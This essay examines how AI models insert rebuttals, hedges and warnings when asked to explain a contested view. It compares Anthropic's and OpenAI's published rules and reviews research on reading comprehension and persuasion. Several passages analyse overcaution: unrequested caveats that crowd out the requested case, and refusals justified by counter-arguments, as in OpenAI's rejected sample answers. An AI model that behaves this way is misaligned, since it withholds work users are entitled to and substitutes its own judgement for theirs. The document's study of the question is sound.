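# Rebuttals and caveats inserted when an AI is asked to explain a view

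## Requests to explain a view, and where objections can go

People often ask an AI model to explain a position, such as the case for a land tax or the doctrine that nobody has free will. The model can present the position as its supporters would, or it can add material they would leave out, like a counter-argument after each argument, an "arguably" before each claim, or a closing block of criticism. These additions can keep a reader from mistaking one side of a dispute for the whole of it. They can also take up so much of the answer that someone who wanted to understand the supporters learns mostly what their critics think.

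Which of these happens depends on what is added and where. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists and communication researchers studied closely related questions about persuasion, how people understand texts and how they respond to corrections. AI developers have had to choose rules for their own models, and two of the largest, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish theirs.

### What the user wants to know

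A user who types "Explain the case for limiting city buildings to three storeys" wants to learn what the position (the *requested view*) claims and why the people who sincerely believe it (its *holders*) do so. Whether or not the limit is good policy, the answer succeeds if the user can then give a holder's reasons in a form that the holder would accept. The ideological Turing test measures roughly this ability.

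Other questions on the same subject need different answers. A user who asks "Should cities limit buildings to three storeys?" wants to know whether the view is right, so a good answer includes the objections. A user who asks "What do you think of a three-storey limit?" wants the model's own judgement, which it may give or decline to give. If a model treats a request to explain the view as either of these questions, it will add material the user didn't ask for.

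OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, has sample answers to both kinds of request. When a user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, the approved answer has a paragraph on revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a last sentence on the trade-off. When a user asks for an argument for capping city buildings at three storeys, the approved answer contains only the case for the cap. The wording of the request explains the difference, since people disagree about building heights as well as taxes.

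Arguing for a view differs slightly from explaining it. Someone who asks for an argument may want to deliver it at a planning meeting, and would first have to edit a speech that had a rebuttal after every paragraph. OpenAI tells its models to prefer "an immediately usable artifact" over one that leaves the user with more work. Someone who asks for an explanation is the reader and can easily skip a caveat, though they may understand the view less well if they do. Both requests call for the reasons people hold the view, and the developers' rules mostly treat them together.

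Some requests name a topic but no side. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a jirga is (a traditional council of elders that settles disputes) and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes what people value in jirgas, mentions in half a sentence that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights, and finishes on why communities keep them. The answer OpenAI rejects adds that modern courts should probably replace them. The criticism in the approved answer is a fact about the institution, and an encyclopaedia article would include it. "Explain utilitarianism" is similar, since a textbook chapter on it would normally cover the standard objections. "Explain why utilitarians think we should give most of our income away" is different, because the user has asked to hear one side.

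### Rebuttals, hedges, attributions and warnings

A *rebuttal* is a reason against a point in the requested view. For example, supporters of low buildings say such buildings keep residents in touch with the street. A rebuttal would be that a low height limit leaves fewer residents to fill the street. A rebuttal adds a new claim to the text, usually one that someone who holds the view would dispute.

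A *hedge* weakens a claim without adding a new one, as in "low buildings *may* keep residents in touch with the street". A reader can't tell from the wording whether the doubt belongs to the people who hold the view or to the model explaining it. If those people say that low buildings "tend to" have this effect, the hedge is part of their view, and a model that drops it misreports them. A model also misreports them if it adds "may" to a claim they make without qualification, because it gives them a doubt they don't have.

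*Attribution* means saying whose claim it is, as in "supporters argue that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street". It lets a model state a claim at full strength without vouching for it, which a hedge can't do. But "supporters point out" suggests the claim is true and "supporters allege" suggests it is doubtful, so a writer can use the verb alone to cast doubt without giving a reason.

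A *warning* tells the reader how to take or use the text, such as "this is one side of a dispute" or "check your local planning law first". In an OpenAI example, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by ethnicity and by parents' education. The approved answer gives the figures, then cautions that many factors contribute to the differences, including income and access to good schools. This caution doesn't dispute the figures, but it helps keep readers from drawing hasty conclusions from them.

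*Caveat* is the general word for a rebuttal, a hedge or a warning. Attribution is not a caveat, because a phrase like "supporters argue" does not by itself weaken the point.

An objection can also be part of the view being explained, since people who hold a view have usually heard the arguments against it. A supporter of height limits may bring up housing supply in order to answer the objection, by saying that closely packed three-storey terraces can house many people. A faithful explanation would include both the objection and the reply. Persuasion researchers call a message that gives only the advocate's own arguments a *one-sided message*. A *refutational two-sided message* mentions opposing arguments and answers them, and a *non-refutational two-sided message* mentions them without answering them. When an AI model adds its own rebuttal without including a reply from the view's holder,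 the result resembles the non-refutational kind, even though the model isn't advocating anything.

### One case in four arrangements

OpenAI's three-storey prompt is a convenient example because most readers can follow the dispute and few will feel strongly about it. The three points below are a shortened case of that kind. The first follows OpenAI's approved answer, which is about human scale and street life.

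In the *plain* arrangement the points stand alone:

> 1. Low buildings keep residents in touch with the street, because people on the top floor can still recognise a neighbour and call down.
> 2. Low roofs let sunlight reach pavements, courtyards and ground-floor rooms.
> 3. One limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty while they hold out for permission to build a tower.

With an *opening frame*, one sentence at the start says whose case this is, or that people dispute it:

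> Supporters of a three-storey limit make the following case, which others dispute. Low buildings keep residents in touch with the street, because people on the top floor can still recognise a neighbour and call down. Low roofs also let sunlight reach pavements, courtyards and ground-floor rooms. Finally, one limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty while they hold out for permission to build a tower.

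In *interleaved placement* a rebuttal or other caveat follows each point at once:

> 1. Low buildings keep residents in touch with the street, because people on the top floor can still recognise a neighbour and call down. However, a low limit means fewer people on the street.
> 2. Low roofs let sunlight reach pavements, courtyards and ground-floor rooms. But tall buildings with wide gaps between them can let in as much sun.
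> 3. One limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty while they hold out for permission to build a tower. Yet the limit also reduces how many homes can be built, which makes homes cost more.

In *end placement* the view comes first, whole, and the objections follow in one block:

> 1. Low buildings keep residents in touch with the street, because people on the top floor can still recognise a neighbour and call down.
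> 2. Low roofs let sunlight reach pavements, courtyards and ground-floor rooms.
> 3. A single height limit for every plot stops landowners from leaving land empty while they hold out for permission to build a tower.
>
> Critics answer that a low limit leaves fewer residents to fill the street, that widely spaced tall buildings can let in as much sun, and that the limit itself restricts how many homes can be built, which makes them more expensive.

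The last two versions contain the same three rebuttals, which take up roughly two-fifths of the words in each. Apart from the connecting words and the mention of critics, the versions differ only in where the rebuttals appear, so a reader who responds differently to them is responding mainly to placement. Comparing the plain version with the interleaved one would mix the effect of placement with the effect of hearing any objections at all.

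Interleaving also restricts which objections can appear. One common complaint about height limits is that they push new homes to the edge of the city, where people need cars. This is an objection to the policy as a whole and doesn't address any of the three points. It fits easily at the end of an explanation, but a model that interleaves has to omit it or attach it to an unrelated point, which a reader may well then think it refutes.

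An answer can combine these arrangements. For example, it can have both an opening frame and an end block, and any of the four arrangements can include hedges or attributions throughout.

### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic puts its rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), these prompts apply on Claude's website and in its mobile apps, but not to the programming interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products. A Claude-based tutoring service, for instance, may not have this rule.

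Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026) puts the rule under the heading "evenhandedness". It covers requests to "explain, discuss, argue for, defend, or write persuasive content for" a political, ethical or empirical position. Claude is to treat these as "a request for the best case its defenders would make", even where it strongly disagrees, and to frame the result as the case others would make. It may decline on grounds of possible harm only if the position is very extreme, such as endangering children or targeted political violence. It is to end by presenting opposing perspectives or empirical disputes.

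In the terms used above, that is an opening frame with end placement. Anthropic specifies where the objections go but not where the framing goes, so attribution inside the text would also satisfy the instruction. A three-storey answer on this pattern would open with the sentence about supporters, give the three points without interruption, and end with the critics' block.

The phrase "its defenders would make" is a useful constraint because *steelmanning*, or stating the strongest version of a position, can produce an argument that no actual supporter uses. A model could defend height limits with a theorem about land auctions, but a resident who supports them because she likes to see the sky would not recognise that as her reason. Anthropic asks for both the best case and the defenders' case. Where these differ, the wording seems to favour what the defenders would say, although "would" leaves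 some room for interpretation.

Claude should end its explanation with objections "even for positions it agrees with". If it added them only to views it rejected, readers could infer its opinion from whether they appeared.

The rule also produces odd results in some cases because it covers empirical positions, including settled ones. If a model followed it literally when asked for the case that smoking causes lung cancer, it would have to end with a dispute that hardly exists among scientists. A sensible model would presumably describe a narrower disagreement, perhaps about the size of an effect, but it would be relying on its own judgement.

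Two other lines in the same prompt affect how long the end block should be. Claude should keep disclaimers and caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. When someone asks for an explanation, it should also give a high-level summary unless the person wants depth. Summarizing shortens the case for the position, but the end block is still required, so the objections can take up a large share of a short answer. The end-placement example above spends a little over half its words on the supporters' case, which would barely meet a literal reading of "most".

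Another, looser instruction is to offer alternative perspectives "where relevant". It is meant to keep Claude from pressing its own views, but a model could read it as permission to put an objection beside any point that seemed to need one. If Claude does interleave objections with its explanations in practice, this instruction may be one cause.

Anthropic's rule changed little between April and September 2026, though most of the edits made the text shorter and a little firmer. In the April prompt for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that Claude "should not reflexively treat this as a request for its own views", which left open that it might do so on reflection. In the September wording, the request is for the defenders' case. In April, Claude was also to frame its answer as the case "it believes" others would make, and Anthropic had cut those two words by September. The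 exceptions and the objections at the end stayed the same.

### OpenAI's rule and its examples

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* makes a balanced answer the default on contested questions. The space each side gets should reflect how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. Under a separate exception, the model "should generally fulfill requests to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". This rule has user-level authority, OpenAI's term for rules that users and developers can override by explicit instruction, so a user can ask for the other side to be included.

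The approved answer in the three-storey example begins with the claim that urban areas should limit building heights, then discusses the bond between residents and street life. It contains no framing, attribution or hedging. The rejected answer is a refusal justified by a rebuttal, which is that height limits could stop cities from growing sustainably and make people more dependent on cars.

This pair supports only the narrow conclusion that a model may open a requested argument in the voice of someone who holds the view, without apologising for it first. OpenAI contrasts arguing with refusing and never compares a plain argument with one that includes objections. The approved answer also trails off in an ellipsis after two sentences, so the full version might end with a paragraph of objections.

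The next example is a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader. This time the approved answer opens with a caveat. It offers aspects of his leadership that one could call effective, "though not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense", and mentions the millions of deaths from forced collectivisation, purges and the gulag. A numbered list follows, starting with industrialisation.

Unlike a frame such as "supporters make the following case", that opening contains a rebuttal. It also changes the thesis, since the user asked about a good leader and the answer defends an effective one. An admirer who thinks Stalin was morally right would find the main point conceded in the first sentence. OpenAI's rejected answer uses nearly the same words about the deaths, as grounds for refusing. Since both answers include the facts about the regime, OpenAI's objection is to giving them in place of the argument.

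The two examples, one about building heights and one about Stalin, don't show a model how to treat subjects that fall between them. Presumably the caveat grows with the moral gravity of the subject, which seems reasonable, but a model has to work out for itself by how much. OpenAI encountered this ambiguity when it had a model rank answers by how well they followed the Spec. It identified the opinion-spectrum sentence as one that "could be interpreted in many different ways", which led to different rankings.

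A third example shows how a one-sided answer can mislead a user who doesn't know it was requested. A developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in the policy. The approved reply is a flat no, followed by the argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know the developer chose this stance. A user who asks for the case for a view knows why the answer takes that side, so giving the argument without caveats misleads that user far less than it would mislead someone who reads the same text without the request.

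OpenAI also warns against over-qualifying in two places. In one, it tells the model to answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", but only where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, as with whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. This plainly doesn't apply to height limits for buildings. In the other, it tells the model more generally to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers because they waste the user's time and because "users may find them condescending". The examples there are stock phrases, such as the remark that there is no one-size-fits-all solution, so the passage doesn't clearly cover a specific rebuttal to a specific point.

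OpenAI comes closest to criticising inserted objections in an example about Independence Day. A user asks whether it is all right to celebrate. The rejected answer acknowledges that the day is a chance to reflect on freedom, then turns with "However" to the nation's failings and the work still to do. OpenAI faults it for implying that there is a correct way to celebrate. The user had asked for reassurance, not an explanation of a view, but the answer looks much like the interleaved pattern because it makes a point and takes it back in the next sentence.

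OpenAI replaced this edition a year later. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a text built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the model can still take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. This keeps the 2025 structure of a balanced default with an exception on request. It is less clear whether the warning against hedging remains. In 2025 it appeared among guidance on length and formatting, and Constantin reported that most style rules had been removed but did not say which ones. The quotations above are therefore evidence of what OpenAI wanted in October 2025, but only a guide to what it wants now.

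They are probably a good guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new text, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model puts its own judgement in place of the user's. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but may not treat its guess about what the user would decide on reflection as a decision the user has already made. Suppose a user asks for the case for height limits, and the model thinks a balanced essay would serve the user better. The model would break this rule by writing the balanced essay instead, but not by giving the case and then mentioning the other side.

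Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI generally writes rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude stresses character and virtue. The approaches are nearly reversed on where objections go, because Anthropic's system prompt has a definite rule about the end of the answer, while OpenAI's 2025 text leaves the model to generalise from a few examples.

### Why the developers want this

The reason OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to stating outright is respect for the user's judgement. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", and wants the model to support people's exploration without steering their conclusions. The theme goes back at least to February 2025, when OpenAI announced that month's edition in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, embracing "intellectual freedom" and saying AI should let people explore and debate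 without arbitrary restrictions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarised the 2026 edition's idea of supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic tells Claude to assume it is talking with a capable adult, and to offer other perspectives so that the person can navigate for themselves.

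Respect for the reader can justify either leaving objections out or including them. A capable adult who asks for one side presumably knows that there is another and can ask for it, which favours leaving objections out. But people need information to judge a view, and someone new to a subject may not know the other side's arguments or that any of them are good, which favours including objections. Putting them at the end is a compromise, since the reader gets what she asked for and can stop before the rest.

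The second reason is the risk of persuading people. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first edition of OpenAI's rulebook included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By October 2025 OpenAI had loosened this rule. When a user says that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, the approved answer now makes the case for taxes, and OpenAI's note reads "Most persuasion is permitted by request". The model still may not pursue an agenda of its own, for example by leaving out certain viewpoints or stressing others. A one-sided case written on request also leaves out viewpoints, but the user chose which side to hear.

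Anthropic mentions influence as a reason for Claude to keep its own opinions on contested political topics to itself, but gives no reason for the closing objections. Concern about influence would explain them too, since a fluent case for one side can persuade a reader who only wanted to know what the case was. The opening frame and the closing objections are for different risks. A reader may mistake the text for the model's own opinion and defer to it, which a frame or an attribution addresses. A reader who knows the opinion is somebody else's may still find the arguments convincing, having met no others. A frame does little about that, and objections might do more. Both risks matter more with many users. OpenAI says it has hundreds of millions, and a slight tilt across that many conversations could shift opinion in a way that one slanted essay could not.

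The third reason is accuracy, though the developers' general rules on honesty need some interpretation to apply here. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The meaning of "right" is obvious for a question about Paraguay's population, but an answer about what supporters of height limits believe can be right about the supporters and wrong about cities. "Supporters hold that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street" is a confident right answer if supporters do hold it, whatever effect low buildings actually have. Adding a needless "may" to that sentence makes it a hedged right answer, which OpenAI ranks lower.

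Some views rest on factual mistakes, and a model that explains the case for a flat Earth has to repeat several. Attribution keeps each sentence true, but a reader who forgets the attribution may come away believing the mistakes, so there is a good argument for including a correction somewhere in the answer. The argument is much weaker when the dispute is over values. If a supporter of height limits gets the number of empty plots in a city wrong, the model has a reason to give the right number. But if the supporter says that a street ought to feel like a place where people know each other, there is no factual error to correct, and one of the other two reasons would have to justify adding "but others prefer tall buildings".

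## What readers understand and remember

How people take in an argument determines whether an inserted objection, such as "but others prefer tall buildings", hinders the reader. Psychologists have studied this process since the 1970s, mostly with news reports, science lessons and trial evidence. Some of their results suggest that readers understand a view less well when they meet objections one at a time. Others, from research on correcting mistakes, suggest that a correction works best right beside the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested how inserted objections affect readers of AI answers.

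### How a reader puts an argument together

Many accounts of reading start from the psychologist Walter Kintsch's idea that a reader forms two kinds of memory of a text. The *textbase* holds the ideas in the sentences, organised as the writer organised them. The *situation model* is the reader's understanding of the subject, which also draws on her background knowledge, inferences and opinions. *Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics* (Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor, 2013) applied Kintsch's work to texts that argue for one side. The reader normally gets the overall position from the title and opening paragraph, and reads later sentences as supporting or opposing it.

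In the plain version of the three-storey case, the user knows the conclusion before she starts reading, because she asked for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. She reads that low buildings keep residents in touch with the street, because people on the top floor can still recognise a neighbour and call down. The word "because" tells her that the second half of the sentence supports the first. For the point to support the limit, she has to add the assumption that being in touch with the street is worth having. The points about sunlight and empty land support the conclusion independently, so she ends up with three separate reasons for it.

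Readers keep track of points for and against a text's position as they read. Wolfe and colleagues timed students sentence by sentence on texts about evolution and television violence, and found that they slowed down for sentences that bore strongly on the text's position, whether for or against. But noticing an objection is easier than stating it. In an earlier experiment that Wolfe and colleagues describe, college students read short one-sided texts that mentioned counter-arguments, and could identify the opposing theme in fewer than half the texts.

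### A rebuttal between two reasons

Since the three points about height limits are independent, a rebuttal after one of them doesn't cut it off from the next. The damage is greater when each reason rests on the one before. Here is a longer version of the point about neighbours, with rebuttals inserted:

> On a low street, people on every floor recognise their neighbours. However, a low limit means fewer people on the street. Neighbours who recognise each other stop to talk. But people in tall blocks talk too, in lifts and lobbies. That is why parents feel safe letting children play outside.

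Someone who holds this view believes that recognition leads to conversation, and conversation makes parents feel safe. In the version above, "That is why" follows a sentence about lifts. The reader has to notice that this makes no sense, go back past the rebuttal and connect the last sentence to the third.

Interruptions reduce readers' recall of a text less than one might expect. In *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, McNamara and Kintsch had 72 undergraduates read eight-sentence paragraphs aloud and interrupted them with unrelated sentences or arithmetic problems, either after each sentence, in the middle of each sentence, or only at the end of the paragraph. The students then wrote down what they remembered. They recalled 24 per cent of the ideas when interrupted either between sentences or in mid-sentence, and 23 per cent when they read the paragraph without a break.

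An unrelated sentence between the sentences of a familiar text slowed readers by about 0.4 seconds per sentence, and a break in the middle of a sentence in an unfamiliar text slowed them by 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. McNamara and Kintsch argue that readers have already stored what they read as a connected structure in long-term memory, so a related word in the next sentence is enough to bring it back.

So interleaving is unlikely to make a text incomprehensible. But a rebuttal about the same street and the same neighbours is harder to set aside than a multiplication problem in a paragraph about body fat. A word that reminds readers of the holder's reason will probably remind them of the objection too. McNamara and Kintsch also scored how many ideas the students recalled, and didn't check whether they knew which idea supported which. Someone could remember every sentence in the passage about neighbours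 and still forget which ones were reasons for the view.

They also found that students given unrelated sentences recalled 18 per cent of the ideas, against 29 per cent for those who did arithmetic. It made no difference whether the extra material came during the paragraph or after it. The first group also had to recall the unrelated sentences, which may explain much of the gap. But if extra prose reduces recall of the main text wherever it appears, moving three rebuttals to the end will still leave the reader remembering less than if the model had left them out.

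### The same evidence in two orders

The order of facts can matter even when readers remember them. Pennington and Hastie (1987) argued in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that jurors build a story of what happened, with motives and causes, and then look for the verdict that fits it best, rather than simply adding up the evidence. Earlier interviews had shown that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they might have chosen a verdict on a hunch and constructed the story afterwards. To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made the stories easier or harder to build.

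The researchers summarised a real murder trial, in which the defendant claimed self-defence, in 100 sentences, half for the prosecution and half for the defence. Each side's 50 sentences were arranged either in *story order*, which followed the original events, or in *witness order*, which followed the testimony in court and put the events out of sequence. The 130 college students who served as mock jurors were split into four groups, one for each combination of orders, and all heard the prosecution's evidence first. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose "guilty".

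| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same evidence, but their conviction rates ranged from 31 to 78 per cent. Each side did better when its evidence was told as a story, and the students also rated a case as stronger in that form. Each group had only about 30 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the effect is large and holds for both sides.

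In later experiments on the story model, mock jurors remembered the evidence equally well in every order, so the order affected how they interpreted the facts rather than which ones they remembered. They reasoned from a whole story when they gave a single judgement at the end, but when they had to give a judgement after each block of evidence, they adjusted their opinion up or down as each item arrived. Interleaved rebuttals may encourage this item-by-item adjustment, since the reader meets a reason to discount each point before she has seen the next.

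These results apply only partly to explanations of a view. A trial is about events, and a listener who hears about a death before the quarrel that led to it has to rearrange them. Separate arguments, such as one about sunlight and one about empty plots, have no natural order. A chain of causes is more like a story, as when landowners keep plots empty, wait for the planning rules to change, and then build towers. Many arguments for historical and economic views take this form, so interleaving rebuttals probably does more harm there than in a list of separate advantages.

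Pennington and Hastie never interleaved the two sides, because the prosecution always finished before the defence began. Interleaving rebuttals breaks up both cases, since the critics' points have to follow the order of the view being explained, so it most resembles hearing both sides in witness order. Putting rebuttals at the end is more like hearing both sides in story order. Those two groups convicted at nearly the same rate, 63 and 59 per cent. But students who heard both sides as stories were more confident in their verdicts than students who heard one or neither that way, which Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted. For an AI answer, this suggests that placement may affect how firmly a reader holds a judgement more than which side she takes. It is weak evidence about understanding, because a verdict doesn't show whether a juror could have retold either story.

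In a later review, *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) reported that jurors summarised the evidence as a narrative rather than a list of points for and against. An answer that interleaves a view with rebuttals gives readers roughly such a list. In many criminal trials, the defence offers no story and only raises doubts about the prosecution's, so jurors build one story and judge how well it holds together. The reader of an interleaved answer is in a similar position, with one case and a series of doubts about it. She may retain the view fairly well but may never see the critics' case as a whole.

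Hastie also described an unpublished experiment on opening statements. When the opening statement prepared mock jurors for the prosecution's story, 75 per cent of them convicted, compared with 40 per cent when it prepared them for the defence's. If a preview helps people fit later evidence into a story, it could be useful to open an explanation with the main argument as well as whose view it is. "Supporters think tall buildings cut people off from the street and from each other" would help the reader follow the case through any interruptions in a way that "Supporters make the following case, which others dispute" would not.

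### Who said what

On a disputed subject, the reader also has to remember who made each claim. Britt, Rouet and Perfetti developed the *documents model* to describe how people do this with several sources. Saux, Britt and colleagues (2016) explain it in *Conflicting but close* with news of a warehouse fire. A detective blames an electrical fault, while a journalist says that an arsonist was caught in the act. As with any text, the reader has to picture the fire and its possible causes. She also has to link each claim to the person who made it, and link the detective and the journalist as disagreeing with each other.

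An inserted rebuttal can leave readers unsure who is making the claim. The interleaved version of the three-storey case includes the line "But tall buildings with wide gaps between them can let in as much sun" without attributing it to anyone. It might be what critics say, what the model thinks, or something supporters admit. A reader who guesses that supporters admit it will later report that they concede the point about sunlight, although they don't. In the end-placement version, the words "Critics answer that" show that all three objections come from critics.

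Disagreement can help people remember sources. In their first experiment, Saux and colleagues gave 40 psychology students 16 short news reports, each with two speakers. The speakers agreed in half the reports and conflicted in the other half. The wording of the two versions differed only slightly, with changes such as "breakdown" in place of "sabotage" and "however" in place of "indeed". Later the students saw the topic and one speaker, and had to name the other. They succeeded for 41 per cent of the conflicting reports and 28 per cent of the agreeing ones. A plausible reason is that readers can make sense of a contradiction only by treating it as two people's accounts, so they pay attention to who the people are.

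A rebuttal might therefore help the user remember who holds the view, as long as the rebuttal is attributed to someone. Both speakers in these reports were clearly identified, whereas in an interleaved answer the word "However" may be the only sign of a new speaker. Even with clear speakers, students who knew that a memory task was coming failed on more than half of the conflicting reports. They only had to say who else had spoken, and matching each speaker to the right claim could well be harder.

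### When an immediate reply helps

Switching between sides may help readers who already have an opinion, since people often form a fuller situation model of texts they agree with. Maier, Richter and Britt describe an experiment in which participants read two texts that fitted their beliefs and two that didn't, either one side after the other or in alternation. Wolfe and colleagues report that participants formed a better situation model of the texts that fitted their beliefs only when each side came as a block. A user who dislikes height limits might understand the two sides more evenly if an explanation alternated between them. But the participants alternated between whole texts, not single sentences. The gap between two sides can also close because readers understand the favoured side less well, which wouldn't help someone trying to learn that side.

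The best evidence for rebutting a view right after stating it comes from science teaching. In a *refutation text*, the writer states a common mistake, says it is wrong, and gives the correct account, often with an explanation. For example, a writer might say, "Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. This is wrong. Summer comes when your half of the Earth tilts towards the sun, so that sunlight falls more directly and for longer each day."

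*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. It reported effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs (*g* = 0.37), putting their average reader ahead of about 64 per cent of people who read a text without a refutation. They reduced belief in the mistakes by a similar amount (*g* = −0.38). Results varied widely between studies, and the plausible range for a new study is −0.53 to 1.26, so a particular refutation text could easily have no effect.

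Danielson and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of refutation texts depended on what the other group read. The benefit was 0.39 against one-sided texts and 0.55 against two-sided texts without a refutation, a difference too uncertain to conclude much from. Readers of refutation texts still learned more than people who had seen both sides. A bare "However, critics disagree" is closer to the comparison texts than to a refutation, because readers don't learn from it which claim is wrong or why.

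The usual explanation is *co-activation*, which Danielson and colleagues take from work by Kendeou and O'Brien. On this account, a learned idea stays in long-term memory, so a teacher can't delete the mistake about the seasons, but she can bring it to mind and put the right explanation next to it. If the two are close together on the page, the student has both in working memory at once and can compare them. When the subject comes up again, the two ideas compete, and the correct one is now more likely to come to mind. A correction several paragraphs later should therefore work less well, and experiments on the timing of fact-checks test this prediction more directly.

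### Learning what a view says, or that a claim is false

This research appears to support interleaving, while the work on stories and sources gives reasons against it. Differences in what readers are trying to learn explain most of the conflict. A student in a refutation study often starts out believing the mistake, so the writer can state it in one line, and the student succeeds by giving it up. A user who asks for the case for height limits may know none of it, and succeeds by being able to explain it to somebody else.

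If co-activation affects the user as it does the student, she will also think of widely spaced towers whenever she thinks about low roofs and sunlight, and the towers may come to mind first. A science teacher would welcome that, but it would hinder a user who wants to understand why her neighbours support the limit.

That is an inference, since the refutation studies tested whether people learned the right answer, not whether they could explain the wrong one. The loss may also be small. If people still remember old ideas after a refutation, a user could know both a point for the view and the reply to it, and lose only some of her sense of how the reasons for the view fit together.

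The refutation studies support correcting a factual mistake on the spot, such as a wrong count of empty plots. They don't support inserting "However, a low limit means fewer people on the street" after the point about neighbours, because that sentence gives a reason to like the policy less rather than correcting a mistake. Danielson and colleagues found no reliable effect of refutation texts on attitudes (*g* = 0.08, from only seven studies).

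### Studies of AI answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether adding caveats to an AI model's explanation of a view affects how well people understand it. The study with the most similar materials is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), in which participants rated a model's default answers alongside one-sided and balanced ones. The researchers measured approval and sorted people's reasons for disliking an answer, such as leaving out credible counter-arguments or ignoring the user's own stance. Approval doesn't measure understanding, because someone can approve of a balanced answer without being able to restate either side.

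Other researchers have tested comprehension of AI text without varying the caveats. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measured what readers learned from AI-written science news. Some articles were on topic but omitted a key relation or stated it loosely, which made the matching question harder or impossible to answer. A misplaced rebuttal could have a similar effect by obscuring how one fact leads to another, even when all the facts are present. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared AI responses in a separate chat with notes attached to the relevant passage, and tested 26 participants' comprehension. Researchers could use the same set-up to test rebuttals in the margin, which would stay close to the points they answer without interrupting the explanation.

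*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) uses a type of question that could test whether readers understand how reasons are linked. Participants read a model's step-by-step reasoning about a maths problem and chose the one step whose removal would change a particular later step. A version for arguments might ask which sentence someone who holds the view would have to give up for "parents feel safe letting children play outside" to lose its support. A reader who picked the sentence about lifts and lobbies would not have followed the argument, even if she could recall every sentence in the answer.

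## What readers come to believe

Someone can understand an argument without believing it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and varied the source named at the end (their paper is reprinted in Schramm, 1960, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*). The students learned as many facts from sources with little credibility, such as *Pravda*, as from credible ones, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but the credible sources changed more opinions. Inserted objections could likewise change what a reader believes about a view without changing how well she understands it.

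Since the 1940s, researchers have compared how one-sided and two-sided messages arguing for the same conclusion affect what people believe. Their results don't transfer directly to AI answers, because the speaker in these studies always favours the view the message defends, whereas the rebuttals a model inserts oppose the view it is explaining.

### Soldiers and the length of the war

In early 1945 the US Army thought its soldiers were too hopeful about a quick end to the war, and wanted to convince them that Japan would take a long time to defeat. The people who made its educational programmes had often debated whether to mention the other side's case. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested this with two radio recordings, and Schramm reprinted their account as well.

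In both recordings, a commentator concluded that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One recording ran for about fifteen minutes and covered only the difficulties, such as the distances and the size of the Japanese army. The other covered the same difficulties and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The writers put each advantage where it was relevant instead of collecting them at the end, so this was an early test of interleaved placement. The commentator in effect argued that the war would be long even allowing for the advantages, without rebutting each one separately.

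The researchers played each recording to 214 men during their weekly orientation meetings, and another 197 heard neither. All the men guessed the length of the war in anonymous surveys before and after. To get a recording's net effect, the researchers took the percentage of men whose guess grew by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage whose guess shrank by at least that much, and corrected for changes among the men who heard neither recording.

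Among men who had expected a war of less than two years, the net effect was 36 per cent for the one-sided recording and 48 per cent for the two-sided one. Among men who already expected a long war, it was 52 per cent for the one-sided recording and 23 per cent for the two-sided one. The first group was about three times as large as the second, so the two recordings worked about equally well overall. The next table also divides the men by schooling.

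| Schooling and first guess | One-sided recording | Two-sided recording |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school, expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Did not finish high school, expected a long war | 64% | −3% |
| Finished high school, expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
| Finished high school, expected a long war | 39% | 54% |

The two-sided recording did better in three of the four groups. It had no effect or a slightly negative one on the fourth, less-educated men who already agreed with the commentator. That group was small, but Hovland and colleagues put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in a hundred. They suggested that these men may not have thought about the American advantages until the commentator mentioned them. If so, the result matters for people who ask an AI model about an unfamiliar subject, because an inserted objection may be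 the first they have heard.

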